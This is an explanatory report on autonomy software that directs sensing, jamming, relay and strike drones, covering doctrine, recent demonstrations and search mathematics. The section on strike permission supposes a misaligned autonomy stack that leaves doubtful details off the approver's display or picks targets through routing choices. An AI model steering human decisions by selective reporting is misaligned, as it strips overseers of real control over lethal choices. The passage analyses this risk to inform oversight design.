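# Autonomous control of sensing, jamming and relay aircraft in mixed drone groups

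## Mixed drone groups, their roles and who commands them

A mixed drone group is a set of uncrewed aircraft that do different jobs on one mission. Some look for targets, some jam the opponent's radios or radars, some pass messages between the other aircraft and the people in charge, and some carry weapons. Armed forces have flown drones in all four jobs for years, usually with a separate crew for each aircraft. The newer element is the autonomy stack, the layers of software that turn a mission order into routes, tasks and payload actions for every aircraft in the group.

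*Unarmed and Dangerous* (Holland Michel, 2020) cites a count in which only 12 of the 95 countries with active military drone fleets had confirmed armed aircraft, excluding single-use drones with a built-in warhead. Public debate is mostly about armed drones, but the report describes how the unarmed majority makes other weapons deadlier. The count is old, and small quadcopters now inflict most of the battlefield casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. But those quadcopters also need something to find their targets and carry their signals.

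### Why one aircraft cannot do every job

Weight is the most obvious reason to divide sensing, jamming and relay among different aircraft. Small commercial drones in 2023 carried between half a pound and five pounds, according to Task & Purpose, and the battery that powers the flight usually has to power the payload too. Holland Michel noted that an Israeli firm marketed a 35 kg jamming payload for drones. The smallest class in a US Defense Department table, reproduced in *Mini-Drone Swarms*, ends at 9 kg for the entire aircraft. Payloads do shrink, and Janes reported that the US Air Force had asked industry for data-relay and electronic warfare payloads made specifically for small drones. Even so, an aircraft that carries one of them has less room and power for anything else.

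The jobs also require aircraft to be in different places. A camera works best close to its subject, while a relay works best high up, with a clear line of sight to both of the stations it connects. Cost is another reason to separate the jobs, because the group's most expensive sensor would be lost if it were mounted on an aircraft designed to explode.

*A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (Joshi, Chu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several ways a group can be mixed. Identical aircraft can have different roles, which the paper calls heterogeneity by nature. The aircraft themselves can differ, as when a high-flying fixed-wing drone maintains the radio link for quadcopters below. Or the vehicles can work in different spaces, some in the air and some on land or water. Whoever directs the group has more flexibility when the aircraft are identical, because software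 can reassign their roles in mid-mission. Differences in hardware may fix each aircraft's duties. If the only jammer goes down, for example, a camera drone cannot replace it.

All the worked examples use the same invented group of two sensor aircraft, two jammers, one relay, three strike aircraft, and one human approver, who must consent before a strike. Each type of aircraft has different hardware, so none can take over another type's role.

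Joshi and colleagues propose measuring how mixed such a group is by scoring how different the two aircraft in each pair are, then averaging the scores across all pairs. The eight aircraft in the example group make 28 pairs. If a pair with the same job scores 0 and any other pair scores 1, then 5 pairs score 0 and 23 score 1, which gives an average of 23/28, or about 0.82. The measure does not show which aircraft has no substitute. A group with one jammer and two relays would also score 0.82, although it could lose a relay and carry on, which the example group cannot.

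Their resilience index comes closer to that. It divides mission performance after a failure by performance without one, then averages the result over a list of failures. If the list covers the loss of each of the eight aircraft in turn, and losing the relay ends the mission while any other single loss has no effect, the index is 7/8, or 0.875. The score is high even though one failure on the list ends the mission. The list also leaves out the software that directs all eight aircraft unless the analyst adds it.

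### The four roles

| Role | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | An area to search and a description of what counts as a target | Detections, identifications, positions and tracks |
| Jamming | The emitters or receivers to disrupt, with a place and a time | Radios, radars or navigation that work badly for the opponent while the jamming lasts |
| Relay | Messages from one party | The same messages, delivered to a party the sender could not reach directly |
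| Strike | An approved target and a route to it | Physical damage |

Sensing covers cameras and electronic support, which is listening for radio emissions to detect, identify and locate their sources. The results feed the common operating picture, which merges positions, detections and threats into one display that people and software use to make decisions.

Jamming is the most common form of electronic attack, which uses radio energy to disrupt or deceive an opponent's radios, radars or navigation. According to Holland Michel, jamming supports strikes mainly by hampering the opponent's defence and counterattack while other weapons land, and by suppressing air defences so that strike aircraft can get in.

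The record suggests that strike missions can depend on the relay, though it looks like the least important of the four roles. According to figures Holland Michel collected, three US aircraft carrying a relay system called BACN took part in more than 7,000 combat strikes in 2016. He also noted reports that Navy strike crews had refused certain missions without it because nothing else connected them with their ships.

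Sensing, jamming and relay are the information roles, as opposed to strike. Some sources class jamming with attack instead. The US Army counts electronic attack, which includes jamming, as a category of "fires", alongside artillery. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, sorts swarm members into attack, sensor, communication, decoy and mothership types, and lists electronic attack among the payloads of attack drones. Sensing can also overlap with strike, since a drone that holds a laser spot on a target guides the weapon another aircraft drops. The division is useful because the usual human safeguard, permission to strike, applies only to the strike role.

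### From detection to strike

Militaries commonly describe an attack as a sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the phrase to a 1996 speech by the US Air Force chief of staff, Ronald Fogleman, who spoke only of finding, fixing or tracking, and targeting; others later added "engage" and "assess". The steps below apply *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* to the example group and a single missile launcher hidden in its search area.

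In the find step, one sensor aircraft searches according to the commander's priorities and detects a vehicle that might be a launcher. In the fix step, the second sensor aircraft leaves its own patch unwatched to confirm what the vehicle is and exactly where it is. In the track step, at least one sensor aircraft keeps the vehicle in view. If the group loses sight of the vehicle, it goes back to fixing, or even to finding.

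The human approver acts at the target step. Someone has to choose the intended effect and the weapon, check the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate the harm to bystanders, and obtain approval. In the example group, the approver does this using pictures and positions that the sensor aircraft produced and the relay delivered.

In the engage step, the order travels back over the relay to a strike aircraft, and the doctrine requires that it arrive and that the weapon's operator understand it. The jammers are used most in this step, to suppress the air defences along the route. In the assessment step, a sensor aircraft looks at the launcher again and the relay carries the result back, so the approver knows whether to consider a second attack. This second look is still needed even with better autonomy. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a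 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, predicts a continuing need for damage assessment, ideally with high-definition video. It adds that such video links can degrade suddenly after a few kilometres, so something has to rebroadcast them.

In this walk-through, sensing supplies information for every step, and the relay carries nearly everything the approver sees or orders. The strike aircraft act in only one of the six steps, but nobody can undo that step, so the number of steps is a poor measure of each role's influence. The process is less orderly in practice. The doctrine describes it as iterative, with steps that sometimes run in parallel. It also notes that when an armed aircraft detects the target itself, finding and fixing can almost merge, and targeting and engaging may go ahead without a lengthy approval process.

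Another rule in the doctrine is that authority to engage should go to the command post with the best information or awareness of the situation. The rule was plainly written with people in mind, since its examples are crewed surveillance aircraft and forward air controllers. In a mixed group, though, the software that merges the sensor data may well have the best information, in which case following the rule would shift authority towards the software.

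### Steering an aircraft, directing a group, commanding a force

Most people picture a drone pilot steering a single aircraft. This level of control takes a lot of labour. The Straits Times reports that even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it flies a pre-programmed path.

Commanding a whole force means deciding which operations to run and what to spend on them. Planning at this level takes days. The US Air Force normally issues orders that cover 24 hours and begins detailed planning about 72 hours ahead. On 30 September 2026, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum that sets a path to a new combatant command for autonomous systems by October 2027, though The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the command as still a concept.

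Directing a group on one mission lies between the two, and is the level at which one program can handle all four roles. Ukraine's defence ministry describes a simple version for cargo drones in UNN's *Group control of drones has allowed the delivery of supplies* (November 2026). The operator marks an area on a map, the software plans collision-free routes for the whole group, and the operator takes manual control only in the last minutes. The ministry credits the method with doubling one battalion's deliveries in a month. The Ukrainian company Swarmer reportedly went further in September 2025, when one operator in charge of a scout and two bombers found a target with the scout and the bombers engaged it automatically.

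The United States is trying to buy general software for commanding mixed drone fleets. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into tasks for a whole fleet. People would state desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with the usual practice, in which a trained operator constantly directs each uncrewed vehicle through all but the most basic tasks. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, evaluators test the entries live and vendors who fail a round drop out. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported that the Pentagon announced progress on 19 November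 2026 but will publish results only when the challenge ends.

Robert Tollast, writing for RUSI, argues that autonomous, collectively intelligent swarms have not appeared on Ukraine's battlefields on any meaningful scale, and that "single operator, multi-platform" is a better name for current technology. He reports that a 2007 study put the limit for reliable control at five vehicles, and that it is now possible with 100. In tests in 2026, developers also flew software that directs several roles at once.

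At this middle level, people normally keep control of the objective, the area and the permission to strike. The autonomy stack handles the rest: which aircraft searches where, when a second sensor should take a closer look, which detections reach the display and in what order, when the jammers transmit, where the relay flies, and which strike aircraft stands ready. This split can change. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that in September 2026 people drew the map a Swedish drone used but let the drone pick its own target, which it then bombed.

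### What keeping the permission to strike leaves open

If people keep the authority to approve strikes but delegate the other roles, they may have little say over which strikes happen, even with an unconditional veto. Their job titles therefore don't show how much they have delegated.

A case from 2011 shows the problem without AI. An unarmed US Predator near the Turkey-Iraq border detected a group of people who analysts thought might be Kurdish fighters. The United States passed the information to the Turkish military, whose aircraft then killed 34 civilians. The decision to strike was entirely Turkey's, and it could have declined, but without the Predator feed and the interpretation that came with it, there would probably have been no decision to make. Holland Michel, who recounts the case, also warns that long drone surveillance can give even a careful unit false confidence. In September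 2016, after Reapers had circled a Syrian base for two days, US-led forces mistook the soldiers there for Islamic State fighters, and jets killed more than 60 of them.

Leverage is how far a party can change the outcome by its own choices, given what the others can do without it. Its two forms are blocking, which prevents an outcome, and steering, which brings about the outcome the party prefers. Formal measures exist, but the example group is enough to show why the two forms need separate treatment.

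Suppose the search area holds two launchers, the approver would consent to a strike on either, and there is time for only one. The approver can block both strikes by refusing. The autonomy stack can also block them by failing to deliver the request or the consent, provided that the aircraft are set to hold fire without consent. (An aircraft's lost-link behaviour is what it is set to do when it loses contact with its human supervisors.) But if the stack shows the approver only the eastern launcher, the stack has in effect chosen the target, even though the approver can still refuse the strike and every report is true.

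This steering has limits. If the approver would refuse a strike after a truthful report, the stack could get consent only by giving a false picture, which is riskier to produce and can be caught. The condition "given what the others can do without it" also matters a great deal. If a soldier on a hill has seen both launchers and has a separate radio, the approver can ask about the western one, and the stack loses most of its ability to steer the decision. The second sensor aircraft gives no such protection, because the same software directs it.

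This kind of leverage may be only a convenience when the software behaves well, but it is a worry if the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and commanders did not intend. Such a system need not be hostile. For example, a software stack rewarded in training for confirmed targets might learn to leave doubtful details off the display. An ordinary fault, such as a dirty lens, hides things regardless of what they are, and the other sensor aircraft may well see what the first one missed. The errors of a stack with an unintended goal would favour that goal, and both sensor aircraft could report the same errors.

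## Systems that have directed several roles at once

In public demonstrations up to late 2026, one program typically worked with two or three of the example group's four roles, on a test range or in simulation. Most accounts come from the companies that sell the software, and they are clearer about which equipment took part than about which decisions people left to the software.

In the 2010s DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tried an early system of this kind called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE). It was meant to let one person supervise a team of aircraft that could continue the mission when jamming cut their link to that person. In flight tests in Arizona in 2018 and 2019, a few real aircraft flew alongside simulated ones, looked for targets and made mock attacks against simulated air defences. The public account of the results is DARPA's own. Other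 military projects of the period were simpler. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*, the Navy's SWARM events used about a dozen autonomous boats in very basic manoeuvres, and its LOCUST drones followed choreography.

### DiSCO and Hivemind

The demonstrations that come closest to putting the information roles under one software stack combine two products. DiSCO (Distributed Spectrum Collaboration and Operations), from the US defence contractor L3Harris, merges the radio signals picked up by many separate receivers into one picture of the threats. Hivemind, from the San Diego company Shield AI, flies aircraft without a remote pilot.

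DiSCO was used for sensing in its early exercises. L3Harris (2024) says it shared radio-signal data in real time at Valiant Shield, a US exercise in the Pacific. Defence Connect's *L3Harris, US military trial DiSCO spectrum warfare at Talisman Sabre 2025* reported that US forces used it the next year to detect the radars of ships at sea.

In February 2026 the two companies connected DiSCO to Hivemind in a hardware-in-the-loop simulation. In this kind of test, engineers feed simulated signals to real equipment, whose responses change what happens next in the simulation. They can learn whether the parts work together, and fast enough, before anything flies. However, the test is only as realistic as the simulated signals, which may be cleaner than real radio conditions.

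All three information roles were present, but there was no strike role. According to L3Harris (2026), a radio payload provided electronic support, and a relay platform handled communications. Green Wolf, an L3Harris electronic warfare vehicle, had equipment for electronic attack and detection. DiSCO merged the threat data from several aircraft into a common operating picture of the radio spectrum, which aircraft running Hivemind used to find and manoeuvre through safe areas.

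L3Harris says much less about what the software did with the jammer and the relay. It does not report that Green Wolf jammed anything in the simulation or that Hivemind would have decided when to jam, and it does not explain who chose the relay's position. The decisions it describes are about where aircraft should fly, given what the sensors had found. The simulation therefore included three roles, but it is weak evidence that one program made the decisions for all three.

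### Jamming in an Army experiment

In April 2026, L3Harris reported actual jamming in a US Army experiment in which several drones carried Deceptor, a compact electronic warfare payload connected to DiSCO. According to L3Harris (2026), the system detected and located radio emitters, merged data from multiple sensors and then jammed the emitters.

The company calls this an autonomous capability that reduces the burden on operators, but it does not say who authorised the jamming. Perhaps a person approved each emitter. Or perhaps a person set the rules beforehand, such as an area and a type of signal, and the software jammed whatever matched. A company could reasonably call either arrangement autonomous. In the second, nobody would have looked at a particular emitter before the drones jammed it, and any mistake in identifying the emitter would have gone straight into action. (How software divides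 targets among jammers is a separate problem, for a later section.)

L3Harris's announcement also omits the name of the experiment, the number of drones and how well the jamming worked, and it quotes only an L3Harris executive. It does not mention Hivemind, so the case shows sensing and jamming within DiSCO but provides no evidence about Shield AI's software.

Deceptor also lets a drone help find an emitter and then jam it with the same payload, whereas the example group divides these jobs between separate aircraft. The whole sequence from detection to jamming therefore happens within the information roles and never reaches the human approver.

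L3Harris showed Deceptor again at the Army's Project Convergence exercise in California. The company's August account (L3Harris, 2026) lists the payload among several products but gives no detail about its autonomy.

### The July flight

The companies then moved from simulation to a live test range. In a flight they announced on 16 July 2026, Hivemind ran on board a Green Wolf. Several drones carried Deceptor payloads, sensed and characterised threats the system had no prior information about, and shared the data through DiSCO. According to L3Harris (2026), Hivemind used the data to send follow-on aircraft through a safe operating zone without human input.

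The companies say the aircraft "responded to" electromagnetic threats, but the only response they describe is the change of route. Green Wolf and Deceptor can both carry out electronic attack, but the announcement does not report any jamming. It also describes no relay aircraft or strike. Shield AI (2026) published the same text on its own site, so both companies vouch for the account, but neither cites an outside evaluation.

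Rerouting gives the software considerable influence, even if it sounds like the least controversial thing such software could do, since almost everyone wants aircraft to avoid air defences. The companies have not published their method, but the textbook version is simple. The software uses measurements from several receivers to estimate the position and type of each threatening emitter. It marks the area around each emitter where an aircraft would be in danger and treats everything outside those areas as open. A route planner then finds a path through the open space.

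Sensing errors therefore cause routing errors. If the sensors miss a radar, the software may send an aircraft into danger, and if they report one that is not there, aircraft avoid ground they could have crossed.

Suppose again that the example group faces launchers in the east and the west and has time to strike only one. The software places a radar beside the western route and sends the strike aircraft east. By the time the human approver receives the request, the aircraft can reach only the eastern launcher. The display shows both launchers this time, but the software has already chosen between them by making what looked like a navigation decision.

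If the radar is real, this is what the commander would want. But only an outside source, like the soldier on the hill, could tell the approver whether the radar is real.

### A relay for faster aircraft

The clearest example of a relay's role is a 2026 flight in Oklahoma. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma*, based on the company's announcement, describes Hivemind coordinating one V-BAT and several Hornets, with nobody steering the individual aircraft. The V-BAT takes off and lands vertically, and the US Navy and Marine Corps have used it for reconnaissance. The Hornet, made by the European company Destinus, is a faster drone intended for strike.

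In this test the V-BAT acted as a relay between the ground control station and the Hornets. It was part of a mesh network, in which messages can take another path if one link fails. The team had loaded mission plans before launch. When new instructions arrived during the flight, Hivemind changed the flight paths and formation to suit them.

According to Defence Blog, the V-BAT relay allowed mission changes to reach a Hornet that was too far away to receive commands directly. Without the relay, the Hornet might continue with its original plan or return home, but in either case it could no longer respond to new information.

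Defence Blog does not say whether Hivemind chose the V-BAT's position or people fixed it in the plan. If people fix the relay's position, they also decide roughly where the group will have contact with the ground. Software that can move the relay can extend that contact or let it lapse, perhaps only because it gave another task priority.

In the test, strike-capable aircraft flew in formation and accepted new instructions through a relay. There is no report that they searched for or attacked a target or carried live warheads, and no report of jamming. This evidence is narrower than the site's description of the test as a confirmed step towards mixed swarms that include strike aircraft.

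### EVEREST in Taiwan

L3Harris held a larger demonstration, EVEREST: Pacific Vigilance, in Taiwan in November 2026 (11 to 13 November, according to the company's event page). The invitation, *EVEREST*, listed three "lanes" of live demonstrations. One was to show tactical units using electronic warfare, uncrewed systems and resilient communications to detect, track and engage threats. Another was about cooperation between soldiers and civilian agencies in a disaster.

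As described, the event had most of the elements of a mixed drone group, but the invitation describes many systems sharing one network and one operating picture, not one program that directs the aircraft. The military and civilian participants also kept separate authorities. The company's one-line summary afterwards, which appears beside an older announcement from L3Harris (2025), says that it and its partners demonstrated military and civil scenarios. The summary does not mention drones or jamming.

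### What the Orchestrator challenge asks for

The Pentagon's $100 million Orchestrator challenge is the most direct attempt to buy a single software layer for a whole mixed fleet. It covers air, ground and water vehicles from different makers. The public descriptions list types of vehicles and commands, but include no requirement that an entrant handle sensing, jamming, relay and strike together.

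Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes a sample order from the guidance for companies, which tells vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Software first has to translate the order into a rule, which an operator can check by reading the rule back. Later, it has to judge from sensor data whether something that has crossed the line is a threat, and it may have to do so when nobody is in contact.

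The guidance requires the Orchestrator to work with intermittent connections, and it may eventually have to run without access to the cloud. It must also give operators a realistic picture of what they can reach and what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". This requirement is sensible, but the same software directs the vehicles and produces the picture, so an operator who wants to check it needs separate evidence that the vehicles are still receiving commands.

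Lieutenant General Frank Donovan led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), one of the challenge's sponsors, when the challenge opened in January 2026. He said in the Defense Innovation Unit announcement that the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. The announcement does not describe how evaluators would measure that understanding.

Several AI companies wanted a part in the contest, and some drew the line at translation:

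- OpenAI joined through two defence companies. Its technology would turn spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or select targets, according to people who spoke to the news agency for Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026).
- Google withdrew on 11 February, after its proposal had succeeded. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).
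- Anthropic submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).
- SpaceX and xAI also entered, according to The Decoder.

The Decoder reports that some defence officials, like OpenAI, wanted to limit generative AI to translating commands and keep it from controlling the drones' behaviour. This limit would reduce the mistakes a language model could make, but in the Line Bravo order, another program, not a person, would judge what counts as a threat.

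The Pentagon has not named a winner. Companies were originally due to start testing within 10 days of selection and move through progressively harder stages over about six months, but the contest was still running in November 2026. In May, testimony to the House Armed Services Committee (2026) described it as the department's largest prize challenge ever. A July memorandum put DAWG and the department's swarming software under a new office for uncrewed systems, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. DAWG's proposed budget is far larger than the prize. MeriTalk puts it at over $54 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, up from $225.9 million.

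### Demonstrations built around the strike

Other developers have concentrated on the strike itself. On 13 January 2026, at a military range in Florida, one operator used software from the drone company Auterion to send three armed drones against three targets at once. *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (Inside Unmanned Systems, 2026) reports, from the company's press release, that the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of weapons. The software navigated, held the formation, kept the drones out of each other's way and controlled the final approach. Personnel from four US services attended. Auterion claims the test was a world first.

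This division of labour is fairly clear, and much clearer than in the accounts of jamming. But two descriptions of a similar experiment differ on who chose the targets. The Pentagon released a video of a test on 8 January in which a lead drone and three followers struck three mock tanks. The narrator said "the leader drone will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. Both could be true if the lead drone found the tanks and the operator then confirmed them, in which case the operator was choosing from what the drone had found.

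In Munich in December 2025, Auterion combined sensing and strike aircraft from three manufacturers under one operating system. Two fixed-wing aircraft did the reconnaissance, and eight small attack drones carried out the engagements. Inside Unmanned Systems reports no jamming or dedicated relay.

Strike drones, unlike those in the information roles, also receive public scores. In August 2026 the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme tested whether drones could find, fix and finish a target, either from 15 km away or at close quarters. Judges considered field performance, operators' opinions and each company's ability to manufacture. The programme planned to order 60,000 drones from the best performers, according to ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) reported that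 Neros, which came first in confined spaces, received an order for 14,000. The contest included electronic warfare as a threat the drones had to survive. L3Harris and Shield AI have published no comparable scores for their joint tests, so outsiders cannot tell how often DiSCO misplaced an emitter or Hivemind chose a poor route.

The British Army's trials come closer to an evaluation by the user. The government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) worked with two industry teams on swarms that people command as a group. Soldiers then spent eight weeks experimenting with a set of eight drones, and more trials are due in 2026 and 2027. The stated purpose is to carry out forward tasks such as surveillance and reconnaissance. Dstl says the trials let the Army judge how well the two systems performed, but it has not published that judgement.

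### Which roles appeared together

The table shows what each account reports. "Present" means the equipment took part but the account does not describe its use in that role.

| Demonstration | Sensing | Jamming | Relay | Strike | Setting | Who vouches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Flight | Auterion, through Inside Unmanned Systems |
| Florida, January 2026 | No | No | No | Yes | Live fire | Auterion, through Inside Unmanned Systems |
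| DiSCO and Hivemind, February 2026 | Yes | Present | Yes | No | Simulation with real hardware | L3Harris and Shield AI |
| Deceptor, reported April 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | US Army experiment | L3Harris |
| DiSCO and Hivemind, July 2026 | Yes | Present | No | No | Flight | L3Harris and Shield AI |
| V-BAT and Hornets, 2026 | No | No | Yes | Present | Flight | Shield AI, through Defence Blog |
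| British Army, 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | Field trials | Dstl |

None of these tests put all four roles under one stack. Doing so may be a small step, because Hivemind has already worked alongside all three information roles in simulation and has flown strike-capable aircraft in Oklahoma. But it may also be harder than the table suggests, because a program in charge of all four roles would have to settle conflicts between jobs throughout a mission, and none of the accounts describes such a conflict. For example, jamming could interfere with the group's own relay, or a sensor might have to abandon one search to help with another.

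## Choosing where to look and what to report

Whenever the example group sends a sensor aircraft to one place, it leaves another unwatched. Active-sensing software uses earlier observations to choose where to look next. It repeatedly picks an observation, updates a map of where targets may be, merges the map with what other aircraft have found, and decides which results to transmit. Most recent papers on active sensing use simulation, and many are about farms or ground robots, but the same mathematics applies to a search for missile launchers.

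### The map and the update

The map divides the search area into cells and gives each one a probability of holding a target. The starting values might come from earlier intelligence or from the terrain. Without such information, every cell can start with the same value.

Suppose a cell holds a target with probability 0.3, and the sensor finds a target that is present 80% of the time. To keep things simple, suppose also that the sensor never reports a target that isn't there. The aircraft looks and finds nothing. Either the target was there and the sensor missed it, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or the cell was empty, which has a probability of 0.7. Bayes' rule divides the first number by the sum of the two:

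0.06 / (0.06 + 0.70) = 0.06 / 0.76 ≈ 0.08

A second look that finds nothing would lower the probability to about 0.02, but only if the sensor's two misses are independent. If the launcher is under a net that the camera can't see through, a second look from the same angle adds almost no information. Software that applies the formula anyway will overestimate the probability that the cell is empty.

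The software needs a threshold below which it treats a cell as clear, for example 10%. Say an eastern and a western cell both start at 30%, and there is time for one look before a strike aircraft needs a route. If the sensor looks east and finds nothing, the eastern cell falls to 8% and counts as clear, so the route goes east. Looking west and finding nothing would send the route west instead. The order of the looks matters because the aircraft needs its route before the search is complete. With time for both looks, the final map would be the same in either order.

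Searching one cell can also change the probabilities for other cells. If the area is known to hold exactly one launcher, finding nothing in the eastern cell raises the western cell's probability from 0.3 to 0.3/0.76, or about 0.39.

In *Information-Driven Collaborative Autonomy for Heterogeneous UAV/UGV Teams*, Pilipovsky (2026) applies this reasoning to three simulated camera drones that search ahead of a ground vehicle. The work comes from the research centre of RTX, a US defence company. The ground vehicle waits until the calculated probability of any threat along its route, including threats the drones have not detected, falls below 5%. In one simulated mission, it waited 31 seconds and reached its goal 10 seconds later.

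A separate test compared three ways of planning the vehicle's route from the same map. A planner that avoided only the most likely position of a suspected target chose a route with a 38.0% probability of a threat. Avoiding the whole region where the target probably was reduced this to 7.3%, and also accounting for undetected threats reduced it to 3.6%. These probabilities were calculated from the map the planners used, so they measure how much risk the simpler planners ignored, not how often a vehicle would actually have met a threat.

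Pilipovsky's software also concentrates the drones' search on the planned route and on suspected targets that might lie along it. This makes sense for an escort, but the drones then gather most of their evidence about the route chosen first. That evidence could later show the route is safe, while the alternatives stay uncertain and so look worse.

### Scoring the next look

To choose between possible looks, the software needs a score for each. A common one is expected information gain, which uses entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. For a cell that holds a target with probability p, the entropy in bits is

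H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is zero when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 0.5. The expected information gain of a look is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

The cell at 0.3 has an entropy of 0.88 bits. A look has a 0.24 probability of finding the target, which would leave no uncertainty, and a 0.76 probability of finding nothing, which would leave 0.40 bits. The expected entropy after the look is 0.76 × 0.40, or about 0.30 bits, so the expected gain is 0.58 bits. The table gives the same calculation for two other cells with the same sensor.

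| Probability of a target | Probability that a look finds it | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 bits |
| 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.58 bits |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.21 bits |

Software that maximises information gain would choose the cell in the middle row first. Software that maximises the chance of finding a target would start with the cell at 0.9, which scores no higher on information gain than a cell that is almost certainly empty. Information gain suits a mapping mission, while the chance of finding a target suits a hunt for a single launcher. Whoever picks the score therefore decides much of where the aircraft will fly, perhaps months before the mission.

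Entropy also doesn't measure whether the answer matters. Washburn, in *Bits, Bangs, or Bucks?*, an essay on how military analysts measure information, describes someone deciding whether to shoot at a tank. The tank has a 0.9 probability of being Red and 0.1 of being Blue, and its serial number is equally likely to be odd or even. The colour carries 0.469 bits of uncertainty and the parity carries 1 bit. A planner that maximises information would therefore read the serial number, although only the colour matters to the decision to shoot.

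An obvious fix is to leave serial numbers off the map and measure entropy only over relevant facts, though Washburn warns that it won't always be obvious which facts are relevant. In a drone group, people largely decide this when they write the description of a target. If a cell can only be "launcher" or "no launcher", checking whether people are sheltering nearby adds nothing to the planner's score.

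### A test of information-gain planning

In *Multi-UAV Active Sensing with Information Gain-based Planning and Belief Fusion*, Habibi and Marques (2026) tested the method on a farming problem, mapping the vegetation in a field 50 m square. At each step, the drone could move in one of six directions or hover, and it took the option with the highest expected gain. Flying higher let it see more cells at once but raised its error rate, from 7% at the lowest altitude to 40% at the highest. The flights were simulated over a map made from real aerial images, though the paper calls this a real-world validation.

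The baselines were a drone that moved at random and one that swept back and forth across the field. Each method's score is the average squared difference between the probabilities on its map and the truth, so lower is better. After 300 steps on the real-image map, the information-gain planner scored 0.0280, the sweep 0.0325 and the random drone 0.1595.

The planner's advantage over a plain sweep was therefore modest. A camera with a wider view made far more difference, lowering the planner's figure to 0.0018 and the sweep's to 0.0041. The result supports information gain as a reasonable way to map a static scene. But launchers, unlike vegetation, may move, and the result is weak evidence about searching for targets that move or hide.

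### Locating a radio emitter

An aircraft using electronic support can measure the direction a radio signal comes from without transmitting. One bearing places the emitter somewhere along a line. A second aircraft in a different place gives a second line, and the emitter should be near where the two cross.

The error in the estimated position depends on where the two aircraft are relative to the emitter. If both are 10 km from it and one bearing is wrong by one degree, the estimate is off by about 175 m when the bearing lines cross at a right angle. If the aircraft are close together and the lines cross at only 10 degrees, the same bearing error shifts the estimate by about 1 km.

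If two aircraft each measure bearings to two emitters, the lines can cross at four points, two of them false. Bearings from a third position usually show which are real. Until then, a radar that appears beside the western route may be a false crossing.

Other methods use the signal's strength, arrival time or Doppler shift (the change in frequency caused by motion), and their accuracy also depends on the aircraft's path. *Closed-form Single UAV-aided Emitter Localization and Trajectory Design* (2025) explains that a single drone cannot locate an emitter from Doppler measurements alone, so it adds arrival times. In its simulation, a drone that kept its original course flew away from the emitter and its estimates got worse, while one that optimised its course located the emitter effectively. *Rigidity-Based Multi-UAV Trajectory Optimization for Rapid Cooperative Emergency Target Localization*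 (2026) uses several drones to locate a transmitter by signal strength, and at each step chooses the flight directions that would give the drones the most informative arrangement.

If the autonomy stack moves a sensor aircraft to keep it safe or within reach of the relay, for example, it may make the group's position estimates less accurate. The display needs to show that loss of accuracy, because a dot on a map looks equally precise whether the estimate is good or poor.

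### Merging detections and counting them twice

Before the software merges two detections, it has to decide whether they show the same object. If it wrongly merges a launcher with a nearby lorry, one of them disappears from the display, while treating two views of one launcher as different objects adds a second launcher that isn't there.

When the detections do belong together, merging them should increase confidence. Say a cell starts with a 0.5 probability of holding a target, and two aircraft each conclude from their own observations that the probability is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Independent evidence multiplies the odds, so together they give 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. But if both conclusions come from a single picture that one aircraft passed to the other, the probability should still be 0.8. If the aircraft share the picture again and the software counts it a third time, the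 odds become 64 to 1 and the probability exceeds 0.98.

*Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) describes double counting, or rumour propagation, as data circulating back to its sender. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026) gives an extreme case in which two estimators start with the same position estimate and take turns sending it to each other. Each treats what it receives as new evidence. The stated variance, a measure of likely error, falls to 1/2 of its original value, then to 1/3, 1/5, 1/8 and 1/13, and continues towards zero, while the estimated position stays the same. After those five exchanges, a stated uncertainty of 100 m has shrunk to about 28 m without any new measurement.

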